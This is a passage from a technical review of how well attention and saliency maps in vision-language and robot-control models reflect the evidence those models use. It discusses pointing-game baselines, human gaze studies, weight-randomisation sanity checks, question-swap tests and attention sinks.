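| CLIP | 7.4 | 20.2 | 12.0 |
| BiomedCLIP | 12.6 | 20.2 | 12.0 |
| MAVL | 29.3 | 20.1 | 11.9 |
| CARZero | 83.7 | 50.5 | 36.5 |

The first three models have almost the same Dice and IoU but very different results in the pointing game. The threshold search probably explains this. A threshold of 0 highlights the whole image, which makes the IoU equal to the fraction of the image that the radiologists marked. If the search chose 0 for these models, the marked regions cover about 12 per cent of an image on average, and an IoU of 12 per cent is no evidence that a map locates anything. A random point would then hit the marked region about 12 per cent of the time, roughly as often as BiomedCLIP and more often than CLIP.

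CARZero's 83.7 per cent is clearly better than chance, but a centred blob or an average map would also beat chance, because pneumonia occurs in the lungs, which occupy similar parts of every X-ray. Only a comparison with those baselines could show how much of CARZero's result depends on the individual patient.

CARZero's hit rate was much lower on other datasets, at 39.1 per cent on VinDr-CXR, which has 21 findings, and 5.6 per cent on pneumothorax (air around the lung), though the latter was still the highest of the seven models. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models locate large, well-defined findings reasonably well but do much worse on small or diffuse ones.

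Models that classified better also did better on the pointing game ($R^2$ = 0.92). This could be because models recognise findings by using the right regions, but training on chest X-rays could also improve classification and localisation separately. A better text vector could also improve both, because the similarity map and the classification score use the same one.

Models with more humanlike saliency maps do not always perform better. Saakashvili (2024), in *Do more 'humanlike' vision-language models perform better on grounding challenges?*, collected human saliency maps for part of VALSE, a benchmark that tests whether models can match captions to images. The maps of four VLMs detectably resembled the human maps, but the degree of resemblance did not correlate with performance, either between models or within them.

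### Human gaze

Christian and colleagues tracked the eyes of 49 students looking at 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. In the description task, 22 students described the scene. In the social task, the other 27 chose a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between each model's map and each student's gaze.

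Gaze maps from two students viewing the same image correlated at only 0.27 on average in the social task and 0.25 in the description task. Christian and colleagues treat these values as the ceiling for a model. The table gives results as percentages of that ceiling, before and after controlling for the average gaze map of the other 199 images. This average map mainly reflects people's tendency to look at the centre.

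| Map | Social | Description | Social, controlled | Description, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 94 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 66 | 54 | 32 |
| Average gaze on other images | 74 | 94 | −2 | −3 |
| Edges | 67 | 80 | 53 | 66 |
| Outlines of people | 98 | 80 | 92 | 72 |

In the description task, Molmo's map matched people's gaze no better than the average gaze map, which contains no information about the image in question. The 94 per cent would therefore be weak evidence on its own. The controlled score is more informative. Molmo still reached 89 per cent of the ceiling, so its maps do reflect where people look in a particular photograph. Qwen3.5 fell to 32 per cent, about half the score of an edge map. (The edge maps had a slight advantage, because Christian and colleagues gave them the amount of blur that worked best.)

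Molmo's maps correlated with edge strength at 0.45 in the social task and 0.38 in the description task, compared with only 0.03 and 0.06 for Qwen3.5. A viewer might find Molmo's maps convincing partly because they follow visible detail. But edges do not fully explain the match with gaze, since Molmo's maps matched gaze better than the edge map did in both tasks. A low correlation with edges does not make a map good either, as Qwen3.5 shows. Christian and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.5's attention follows people and objects in the social task, based on how well its maps predicted brain responses in a separate dataset.

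Outlines of people, taken from annotations without using a VLM, had the best score in the social task. A map can therefore predict gaze very well just by showing where the people are.

Christian and colleagues also trained four small captioning models, combining two kinds of image encoder with two kinds of text decoder. Models with an LSTM decoder, a type of recurrent network, reached 81 to 89 per cent of the ceiling. Those with a transformer decoder reached 47 to 74 per cent. But the LSTM models' maps were almost flat. To measure this, the researchers converted the entropy of each map into an effective number of patches:

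$$n_{\text{eff}} = 196^{H}$$

Here 196 is the number of patches and $H$ is the entropy divided by its maximum. The LSTM models' attention covered about 195 patches, while people's gaze covered about 18 in the social task and 26 in the description task.

A nearly flat map can correlate well with human gaze because rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. These maps average the attention over all the words in a caption. If the weights for individual words are just as flat, the model uses nearly a plain average of the whole image for each word, and the ranking that resembles human gaze has little effect on the caption. Rescaling the maps for display, as is usual, would hide how flat the weights are.

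The LSTM models' maps also changed less between tasks than people's gaze did. For the same photograph, the maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.66 for people and 0.35 for the transformer models. The LSTM models therefore best matched where people looked, even though their attention responded less to the task than the transformer models' did. Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps may have an advantage because people explore an unfamiliar image, while a model receives all of it at once.

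### Choosing which heads to show

The results for Molmo and Qwen3.5 describe one attention head per task, out of 784 in Molmo and 128 in Qwen3.5. Christian and colleagues used four-fifths of the images to choose the head that best matched human gaze, then scored that head on the rest. This limits how much luck could inflate the score, and they estimate that choosing and scoring heads on the same images would have raised the correlation by at most 0.003. The result shows only that the model contains a head whose attention resembles gaze, not that the model's attention as a whole does or that its output relies on that head.

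When researchers select attention heads by how well they match human data, that match is no longer independent evidence of grounding. Suppose each of a VLM's 1,024 heads always highlights its own fixed part of the image. One of them will probably highlight the area where the heart usually is. A researcher who selects heads by their overlap with radiologists' boxes around the heart will choose this one, and it will match the boxes on new X-rays too. Its map would look like evidence of grounding even though it is the same for every patient.

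Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, largely avoid this problem. They were looking for heads that point to the object named in a description, such as one particular banana in a row. They took 1,000 pairs of images and descriptions and kept the heads that gave the image a large share of their attention from the last word of the description. Among these, they looked for heads with compact attention. They marked every patch with above-average attention, grouped adjacent marked patches into clusters, and calculated

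$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of the marked patches in cluster $i$. A single cluster gives $H = 0$, and two equal clusters give about 0.69. The researchers ranked heads by how often they were among the ten with the lowest $H$.

Although this ranking uses no human boxes, heads that ranked higher overlapped more with the named object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every VLM. Kang and colleagues then combined the maps of the top three heads to draw a box. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, 87.2 per cent of the boxes on the validation set of RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with descriptions of objects, had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the correct box. Shikra-13B, a VLM trained to output boxes, scored 87.8 per cent. However, Kang and colleagues chose the number of heads by comparing results on annotated data. Three heads gave an average segmentation score of 67.1 across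 ten VLMs, compared with 58.9 for five heads.

Position probably doesn't explain this result, because the objects appear in different places and a photograph often contains several similar ones, so a head that always highlights the same area would fail. Compactness alone isn't enough either. When the researchers chose the most compact heads separately for each image, the score fell from 87.2 to 67.4 per cent, because some of those heads highlighted a compact area in the wrong place.

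These heads are good evidence that a VLM contains information about where a named object is, but weaker evidence that its answers rely on that object. Choosing compact heads also favours maps that look like a highlighted object. If an answer relied on evidence scattered across the image, such as both edges of the ribcage, the selected heads might leave some of it out.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the heads can help explain errors. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-13B had to find the third banana from the right and chose the wrong one. The head highlighted both the third and the fourth, which fits the explanation that the model confused the two. To confirm this, someone would have to change the head's attention and see whether the model then chose correctly.

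### What a match can show

Comparing a saliency map with a human-drawn box tests the map and the model together, so a faithful map can miss the box and an unfaithful one can hit it. This can be badly misleading. In an invented example, a VLM answers questions about cardiomegaly on 100 X-rays, relying on the heart for 50 of them and on a hospital label in the corner for the other 50. One saliency method is mostly faithful, while another tends to highlight the middle of the image.

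| Method | Hits when the model used the heart | Hits when the model used the label | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly faithful | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% |
| Favours the middle | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% |

The less faithful method scores 30 percentage points higher on the pointing game. But when the mostly faithful method highlights the heart, there is a 90 per cent chance that the model used it, compared with 50 per cent for the other method, which is the same as the chance without a map. A researcher who used the boxes to choose between the methods would therefore choose the one whose maps give no information about whether the model used the heart.

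Maps that miss the expected object can be the most useful ones. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler et al., 2020) shows a map for the label "train" that highlights the rails underneath the train. In another image, where the classifier wrongly reported a train, the map highlighted lines that looked like rails. The first map would fail if it were scored against a box around the train, although it may have revealed why the classifier got the second image wrong. The paper also describes a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so a faithful map should highlight the snow and miss the animal.

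Boxes drawn by people are more informative when researchers have separate evidence of which image regions the model uses. For example, if replacing the heart changes the model's answer and replacing other regions does not, a map that misses the heart is probably wrong.

### Training models to produce matching maps

Some researchers train models so that their maps match the marked regions, hoping that the models will then use the right evidence. Better accuracy may not mean that they do. In 2020, Shrestha and colleagues found that supervision with irrelevant regions helped models for visual question answering about as much as supervision with relevant ones. The improvement therefore did not require the models to learn which regions were relevant. Both kinds of supervision may have helped because any extra training objective makes it harder for a model to rely on the wording of the question.

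*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu et al., 2026) trains VLMs that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its saliency method estimates how much each image patch directly contributes to the score of each word, and traces this contribution through the reasoning to the answer. During training, the model produces eight responses to each question. Each response receives up to one point each for a correct answer, the right format, and the share of its saliency map inside a human-annotated box. Training then makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

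| Model | Share inside the box | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Vision-R1, the comparison without the map reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Saliency-R1 | 30.1% | 38.6% |

The maps clearly moved towards the boxes, but more than half of the improvement also occurred without the map reward. On nine visual benchmarks, Saliency-R1 scored 1.5 per cent higher on average than the comparison model. A version trained with the map reward alone, and no reward for correct answers, averaged just 0.6 per cent lower than the full version.

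Gong and colleagues equate a high share of saliency inside the box with faithful reasoning, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms this share measures plausibility. They also tested the saliency method by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how likely the model still found its original caption. On a scale from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the intact one, deleting 5 per cent of the pixels lowered the score to 71.0, compared with 84.4 when raw attention maps were used to choose the pixels. The method therefore identifies pixels that matter to the model, but this test used a smaller model that had not yet been trained with the map reward.

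Training on the map could make it a worse measure of what the model relies on. The full map adds up the maps for each word of the answer, so a model might earn a higher reward by changing its wording. For example, "the heart is enlarged" might put more of the map on the heart than "yes" does, even if the model would give the same answer with the heart hidden. The method also counts only direct contributions, so the map may miss information that takes another route through the model. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may be more faithful and say they chose this one partly for its speed.

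Better scores on visual benchmarks are some evidence that the model now makes better use of images, but they do not show that it relies more on the boxed regions. To test that, researchers could compare the effect of hiding the boxed region with that of hiding an equally large region elsewhere, both before and after training. They could also repeat the training with boxes around irrelevant regions, a control suggested by the result of Shrestha and colleagues. If accuracy improved just as much, the location of the boxes would not explain the gain.

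Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind What Matters for Reasoning*, go further in building the criterion into the instrument. They select heads partly by how much of their attention falls inside a mask of the relevant objects, then train those heads to put more attention there. The masks come from SAM 3, a segmentation model, using phrases from captions and answers. The extra training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log(\text{share of attention inside the mask})$$

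After training, this loss was lower for the selected heads. Deng and colleagues describe the attention as more grounded, but the lower loss mainly shows that training achieved its objective. The benchmark results are better evidence of a benefit. The table shows the average across four benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-2B.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.0 |
| Ordinary training on the text | 58.8 |
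| Matching attention to the mask patch by patch | 53.7 |
| Increasing the share inside the mask, in selected heads | 65.0 |

One form of guiding attention towards the masks improved answers and another made them considerably worse, so better alignment does not necessarily improve answers. Guiding random heads from the same layers gave a score 3.9 points lower than guiding the chosen heads. Both comparisons used the same masks, so they do not show whether the masks had to mark relevant objects. Training with irrelevant masks would test this.

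### What people can do with maps

Even an imperfect map might help people predict what a model will do. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 participants and a network that labelled objects in photographs. For each of 14 test images, participants predicted whether the network would report a cat or a horse. They first saw 12 similar images with the network's results. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 images, but not for the test image.

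Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction in 14. Participants with maps were no more confident than the others.

The maps had a much larger effect on how participants explained the network's behaviour than on how well they predicted it. Participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 84 per cent of these were visible parts of the animal or objects near it, such as ears, legs or a saddle. Without maps, the figure was 55 per cent, and participants more often mentioned general properties such as the background or colour. This would be an improvement if the network relied on those parts, but the small gain in prediction gives little reason to think that participants understood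 the network much better.

Participants had particular difficulty predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they were right on 79 per cent of the images where the network correctly found the animal, but on 47 per cent where it reported an animal that was not there and 37 per cent where it missed one. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare these cases. The mix of images also makes the overall accuracy hard to interpret. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 images, so someone who predicted this every time would have scored 71 per cent, better than either group. Participants did not know the proportion, but the comparison shows they were far from being able to anticipate the network.

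The study used one older image classifier, one saliency method and only two kinds of animal, so the exact figures may not apply to VLMs. The result is similar to that of the experiment with planted captions, in which people reading saliency maps did hardly better than guessing.

Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that some causes of a model's behaviour are hard to show on a map. When the network missed an animal, its map usually highlighted very little, so participants could not see what was lacking. Properties of the whole image, such as contrast or lighting, can also affect the output without belonging to any one region, and a map may draw attention away from them.

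Maps may also affect trust more than understanding. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether reviews were deceptive with help from a text classifier. Highlighting words in the reviews increased their trust in the classifier's predictions, even when the experimenters chose the words at random.

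## Tests that change the weights, the image or the question

A map can match the box a radiologist drew even if its pattern doesn't come from the model's use of the image. An experimenter can test for this by changing the model's trained weights, the image or the question, one at a time, and checking whether the map changes. A map can depend on some of these but not others. An edge detector's output depends on the image but not on any weights. The map from an attention head that always highlights the bottom left corner depends on the weights but not on the image or the question. A map that highlights the most striking object in a photograph depends on the weights and the image but not on the question, so it looks the same whether the user asks about the dog or the sofa.

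### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test of whether a saliency map depends on the model's weights. They computed a saliency map for one image using a trained image classifier, then replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers and computed the map again. They also randomised the layer below, and continued down until the whole network was random, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large photo classifier. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the rest as trained.

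At each step they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation and two measures of visual structure. A map that explains what the network has learned should look less and less like the original as the learned weights disappear.

| Method | What happened as the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Passed: the map changed |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Failed: the map stayed almost the same, even for a fully random network |
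| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Mixed: the signs of the scores changed quickly, but the outline of the object remained |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back to the input, which makes its maps crisp. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation's scores by Grad-CAM's. An analyst would probably find these maps among the most convincing, but could not use them to tell a trained network from one with random weights.

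The mixed results come from how these methods score black pixels and whether the comparison keeps signs. Gradient times input, like integrated gradients with a black reference, gives every black pixel a score of zero, so in a picture of a white digit on a black background, random weights can only change the scores inside the digit. A white pixel might go from 0.9 to −0.9, which looks identical on a heatmap of absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation stayed high when they ignored signs, but when they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

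Adebayo and colleagues also trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95 per cent of them, which it could do only by memorising. On new images it did no better than guessing. Gradient maps differed substantially between the two networks, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The researchers compare shuffling the labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation stays the same, it does not show how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

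### When the task produces the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could explain some of these failures. A handwritten digit, for example, is the only object in its image, so a good map for the trained network highlights it, and a map for a random network may well do the same. The two maps can then agree without any fault in the method.

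This objection is stronger when stated in terms of what the output relies on. A random network's output is useless for classification, but it still changes when the digit changes, so a faithful map of that network should highlight the digit too.

Yona and Greenfeld describe the task as a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison. The task determines what the trained network learns and also which images the experimenter uses. They propose averaging over several tasks $t$ for which the image $x$ could have served:

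$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues' test corresponds to using only the natural task.

In one test, researchers deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, the guided backpropagation map from this network clearly differed from the map from a random network. They also placed a digit and a shape, such as a rectangle, in one image and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the digit-naming network and the shape for the other.

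The last experiment used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. The trained network's map had positive scores only on the espresso. The maps for a random network and for a network not trained on this task had positive scores on both photographs.

The experiments with two objects come close to the test that Borsboom's causal account of validity requires, because they change what the network relies on and check whether the map changes accordingly. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps mostly by looking at examples, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. These two-object examples are easier to judge than most, since the viewer only has to see which object the map highlights.

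The original result still matters for guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs of single objects, where the maps reveal little about training. But it does not prove that the method never depends on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a method that ignores it, but they worry that the corrected test is too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

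### How researchers have revised the test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) concludes that a method can fail for reasons other than insensitivity to the weights. It notes that the original comparisons used unsigned scores, and that the same method can do well or badly depending on the model and task. The order of randomisation could also make a method fail unfairly. Because the procedure starts at the output, the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the steps and still respond to the bird in the photograph. Any method that uses their activations will therefore keep some of the original pattern in its maps.

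*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both the weight and the label versions of the test from classifiers to networks that locate objects. Given the criticisms, a careful version would keep the signs of the scores, use images that contain several objects, and test the model and task that the maps are meant to explain.

If a map changes when the model's weights are randomised, it passes the test, but this shows only that the map depends on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the layers of a transformer-based image classifier, finds that its maps change a great deal, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees". The test cannot support that conclusion, because a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and then coloured the patches at random would also pass, with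 a correlation near zero between its maps before and after randomisation.

Attention maps from a VLM should also pass the weight-randomisation test easily, because training determines which tokens receive large attention weights and a random network is unlikely to reproduce the pattern. But a VLM can learn to give most of its attention to the same few patches for every input. Its map would pass because randomising the network's weights would destroy this pattern, even though the pattern contains no information about any particular image or question. Detecting this problem requires changing the image or the question.

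### Changing what the user asks

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs as part of *VisionQ*, a study of VLMs that judge images. For each item, a VLM compares the outputs of two to four computer vision methods, shown side by side, and picks the best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. They examined the attention of two small VLMs, Gemma-4-E2B and Gemma-4-E4B, and of VisionQ-Judge, a version of E4B they trained for this task.

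Vu and colleagues' maps show the attention from the answer's position to 280 image tokens, averaged over all heads in selected layers. Under every prompt, 10 to 13 per cent of the image tokens (about 28 to 36) received 86 to 91 per cent of this attention. The researchers call these sink tokens.

These figures do not show whether the same tokens receive the attention each time, so Vu and colleagues also compared maps with each other. They marked the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens in each map and computed the intersection over union of the marked sets, which they call the overlap. Each map has 70 marked tokens, so if two maps share $k$ of them,

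$$\text{overlap} = \frac{k}{140 - k}$$

Two random sets of 70 tokens would share 17.5 on average, an overlap of about 14 per cent, so an overlap of 20 per cent is only slightly more than chance.

They first tried this on 200 photographs from GQA, a collection of questions about everyday scenes. The table gives the range across the three models and the approximate number of shared tokens that each overlap represents.

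| What changed | Overlap | Shared tokens, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the question | 76–78% | 61 |
| The question, with the same image | 27–29% | 30–31 |
| The image | 17–22% | 20–25 |
| Random sets, for comparison | 14% | 17–18 |

This is good evidence that attention depends on the question. The paraphrase control shows that new wording alone does not rearrange the map. A question with a different meaning changed the map almost as much as a different image did.

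The result also limits how much of the map could stay the same across questions. If the same 28 tokens received most of the attention for every question, the overlap would be about 33 per cent even if the other marked tokens agreed only by chance. Vu and colleagues found less overlap than that for a different question. If attention is as concentrated on these photographs as in the judging task, some of the sink tokens must change with the question.

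However, these maps may be better than the ones most users see, because Vu and colleagues chose the layers using 100 questions from a dataset that marks the region containing the evidence. A plain average over all layers could change less when the question changes.

### A judge that looks in the same places

The maps behaved differently when the models compared images. Vu and colleagues kept the images the same and changed the criterion, for example from sharpness to the completeness of an object. They took the new criterion from another category in their list or from a question in a different paper. The table gives the percentage overlap with the original map, with values that exclude sink tokens in brackets.

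| What changed | Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4-E4B | VisionQ-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the criterion | 88.8 (77.4) | 80.5 (67.2) | 78.1 (65.9) |
| Criterion removed | 82.3 (65.9) | 75.8 (57.9) | 72.7 (57.1) |
| Criterion from another category | 79.6 (62.3) | 71.1 (51.0) | 66.6 (50.0) |
| Criterion from another paper's question | 80.8 (64.8) | 74.8 (56.9) | 70.5 (56.3) |
| Different image | 61.3 (30.3) | 42.8 (24.2) | 30.5 (19.6) |

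For VisionQ-Judge, the overlap was still 67 to 71 per cent with a different criterion, only 8 to 12 points lower than with the same criterion reworded. Removing the sink tokens lowered every value but did not change the main pattern.

The bottom row is the most troubling for anyone who reads these maps by eye. In Gemma-4-E2B, maps for different images overlapped by 61 per cent, which means they shared about three quarters of their marked tokens. Much of what a viewer would see in one map would therefore also appear in the map for an unrelated image. Without sink tokens, the overlap was 30 per cent. Some of the overlap may come from the layout, because every item arranges its images similarly.

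Removing sink tokens does not necessarily make a map more faithful. When Vu and colleagues blocked these tokens, all three models' answers changed.

Maps that barely respond to the criterion may still be accurate. Vu and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as sharpness describes a whole image rather than a place in it, so the model has to look at every option whichever criterion it receives. The models also made little use of the criterion, which an accurate map could reflect. VisionQ-Judge was right 58.9 per cent of the time with the correct criterion and 60.2 per cent with none. Blocking attention from the criterion's tokens to the image lowered the probability of the answer by at most 3.7 per cent, whereas the same intervention on the question's tokens lowered it by 25 to 35 per cent for ordinary questions about photographs.

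The criterion had some effect, since replacing it changed 16 to 21 per cent of VisionQ-Judge's answers, compared with about 10 per cent for a rewording. Accuracy did not clearly fall, so the changes may reflect instability more than a response to the new criterion.

### Robots with impossible instructions

Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. A robot either completes a task or does not, so these models allow a direct check on whether the instruction matters. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, gave three VLA models instructions that contradicted the scene. The researchers asked for a white bowl when the only bowl was black, changed the description of the destination, did both, or replaced a spatial relation such as "on" with "under".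 They recorded how often the robot completed the original task.

With correct instructions, the models succeeded 95.8 to 98.8 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the group of simulated tasks. With contradictory instructions, they still completed the original task 76.4 to 99.8 per cent of the time. The largest drop was 19.4 percentage points, for the model π0 when the instruction gave the wrong spatial relation. A real robot arm running π0 also often put a blue cube in an open drawer after the researchers made the instruction impossible. Zhang and colleagues call this linguistic blindness.

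Some of these cases are ambiguous. If someone asks for the white bowl and there is only a black one, a helpful person might hand over the black one. The spatial contradictions are clearer failures, because a robot told to put a block under a table has not followed the instruction if it puts the block on top.

Attention maps from one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, mainly highlighted the same conspicuous regions whatever the instruction. A map that highlights the black bowl when the instruction is "pick up the black bowl" would look much the same if the instruction had asked for a white one. The map could correctly show which part of the image guides the robot and still mislead a viewer into thinking that the robot understood the instruction.

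Zhang and colleagues then shifted attention towards the instruction's words while the models were running. In one group of tasks with contradictory spatial relations, this reduced OpenVLA-OFT's completion of the original task from 90.2 to 58.4 per cent, while its success with correct instructions barely changed. Attention to the words therefore has some effect on this model's actions. The drop was larger for π0, but they used a different form of the intervention on that model, so its result is weaker evidence about attention. A third model, π0.5, showed little consistent improvement.

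*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between plausible attention and the use of language. In π0.5 and OpenVLA, about 60 per cent of the attention to the image fell on the robot and the relevant objects. When a task required the robot to turn on a stove and then put a moka pot on it, π0.5's attention moved from the stove to the pot at about the right time.

Shi and colleagues then replaced object names in seven instructions. Three edits reduced the success rate to 30 per cent, from between 75 and 90 per cent. For example, it fell from 75 to 30 per cent when "moka pot" became "frypan". The other four edits changed the rate by between −10 and +25 percentage points. The words therefore had some influence, but a lower success rate does not show that the robot reached for the frying pan, because it may have failed to pick up anything.

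Their experiments on π0.5 also show how a map could understate that influence. Stopping the positions that produce movements from attending to the instruction reduced average success only from 96.9 to 95.6 per cent. Blocking the earlier exchange between words and image patches instead reduced it to 40.0 per cent. Much of the instruction's effect probably reaches the movements through other positions, so a map of direct attention to the words would miss it.

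### Measuring the constant part

Swapping the question or the whole input shows that a map changes, but not how much of it is common to every input. To measure the common part, a researcher can ask each of several questions about each of several images. The researcher should keep the same layers and heads throughout and use the raw scores, before any rescaling for display.

Let $a_{iq}$ be the score of one patch for image $i$ and question $q$. A two-way analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, splits it into four parts:

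$$a_{iq} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_q + \gamma_{iq}$$

The overall mean $\mu$ is the part that appears for every image and question. The image effect $\alpha_i$ is the average for image $i$ minus $\mu$, and the question effect $\beta_q$ is the average for question $q$ minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{iq}$ is the remainder, which is specific to question $q$ about image $i$.

Consider an invented map with 100 patches whose scores add up to one, so that an even share is 0.01. One patch has these scores:

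| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Image 2 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The overall mean is 0.39, or 39 times an even share. Both images average 0.39, so the image effects are zero. The question effects are −0.01 and +0.01. For image 1 and question 1, the interaction is

$$0.40 - 0.39 - 0 - (-0.01) = 0.02$$

The other three interactions are also 0.02 in size, and two of them are negative. The patch would be bright red in all four heatmaps, but almost none of that colour would depend on the image or the question.

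The researcher can divide each part's contribution by the patch's average squared distance from an even share. Here that average is 0.1449, and the constant part contributes $(0.39 - 0.01)^2 = 0.1444$, or 99.7 per cent. To summarise a whole map, the researcher would add up the contributions and the average squared distances separately over all the patches before dividing.

A small interaction can still matter. The other 99 patches share about 0.61 of the attention, or roughly 0.006 each. If 0.02 moved from the bright patch to one of them, that patch's score would more than quadruple, but the change would be almost invisible on a colour scale that runs up to 0.40. Plotting the interaction separately would make the change visible.

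Some of the interaction will be noise, which the researcher can estimate by asking each question in two or three wordings. If paraphrases also change the score by about 0.02, the interaction in this example is not evidence that the map responds to the question's meaning.

The choice of images also affects the interpretation. In chest X-rays, the heart is nearly always in the same place. A map that correctly moves from the heart to the collarbone when the question changes would change in similar patches for every patient, so the change would appear as a question effect, and the interaction between image and question could be close to zero. Photographs in which the objects appear in different places avoid this problem. The questions should also have evidence in different places, since a correct map need not change if the same region contains the evidence for all of them. The constant part of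 the map is constant only across the inputs in the study, so in a set of only X-rays it includes whatever attention the model gives to X-rays in general.

### Comparing changes in the map with changes in the answer

These tests are more informative when the researcher records the model's answer as well as the map. For example, a researcher could change the question from "Is the heart enlarged?" to "Is the left collarbone broken?" and measure how strongly each answer relies on each region. One way is to replace regions with healthy tissue.

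| | The model's reliance moves | The model's reliance stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The map moves | The map may be faithful | The map responds to something that did not affect the answer |
| The map stays the same | The map misses the change | The map may be faithful to a model that uses the same regions for both |

A researcher who has not measured reliance can tell only which row a map belongs in. A map that passes a substitution test belongs in the top row, so it does not always look the same. It could still be changing only with the words, moving from the heart to the collarbone while the model answers both questions from their wording.

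A failed test is also ambiguous on its own, as the judging models and the robots show. But if the map is nearly constant, users should not treat its bright areas as an explanation of a particular answer, even when the model does rely on them, because the same areas would be highlighted for a different patient.

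## Attention sinks and position effects

Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract attention whatever they contain, so an attention map can keep the same bright patches when the image or the question changes. Researchers first described attention sinks in text-only language models and later found similar tokens in vision transformers and VLMs.

### Sinks in language models

In most language models, the first token receives a large share of the attention from later tokens, even when it only marks the beginning of the text. The models come to depend on this token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that keeping the first four tokens is enough to restore the performance of a model that otherwise drops old text, but that keeping only one or two does not fully restore it.

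*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) traces sinks partly to softmax, which makes each head's attention weights sum to one. The first token can absorb weight that isn't needed elsewhere, because its key scores highly with almost every query and its value adds little to the output. Sigmoid attention without normalisation doesn't fix the total, and models with up to 1 billion parameters that used it developed no sinks.

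### High-norm patches in vision transformers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied bright spots in the attention maps of image encoders, often in plain background. In DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, the patches at these spots had output vectors about ten times as long as the others. Most vectors had a length (norm) below 100, so the researchers treated patches with norms above 150 as outliers. These made up 2.37 per cent of patches.

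The outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to appear where a patch closely resembled its neighbours and so added little information. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on individual patch vectors to find out what information the outliers contained.

| Task | Accuracy from an ordinary patch | Accuracy from a high-norm patch |
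|---|---|---|
| Identify the patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Classify the photograph (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Identify the type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |

The high-norm patches held less information about their own location and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store global information.

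A red spot in the black background beside a patient's shoulder might mark where the encoder stored a summary of the entire X-ray.

Darcet and colleagues eliminated the high-norm patches by training encoders with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image. On one set of photographs, the score of a method that finds objects from the encoder's features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent with DINOv2 but fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent, with OpenCLIP. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by finding the neurons that create the high-norm patches and editing their activations.

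The number of outliers depends on how they are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares encoders by treating the top 2 per cent of norms in each model as outliers. This makes the comparison uniform, but it means that every model has outliers, even one whose norms are all similar.

### Visual sinks in VLMs

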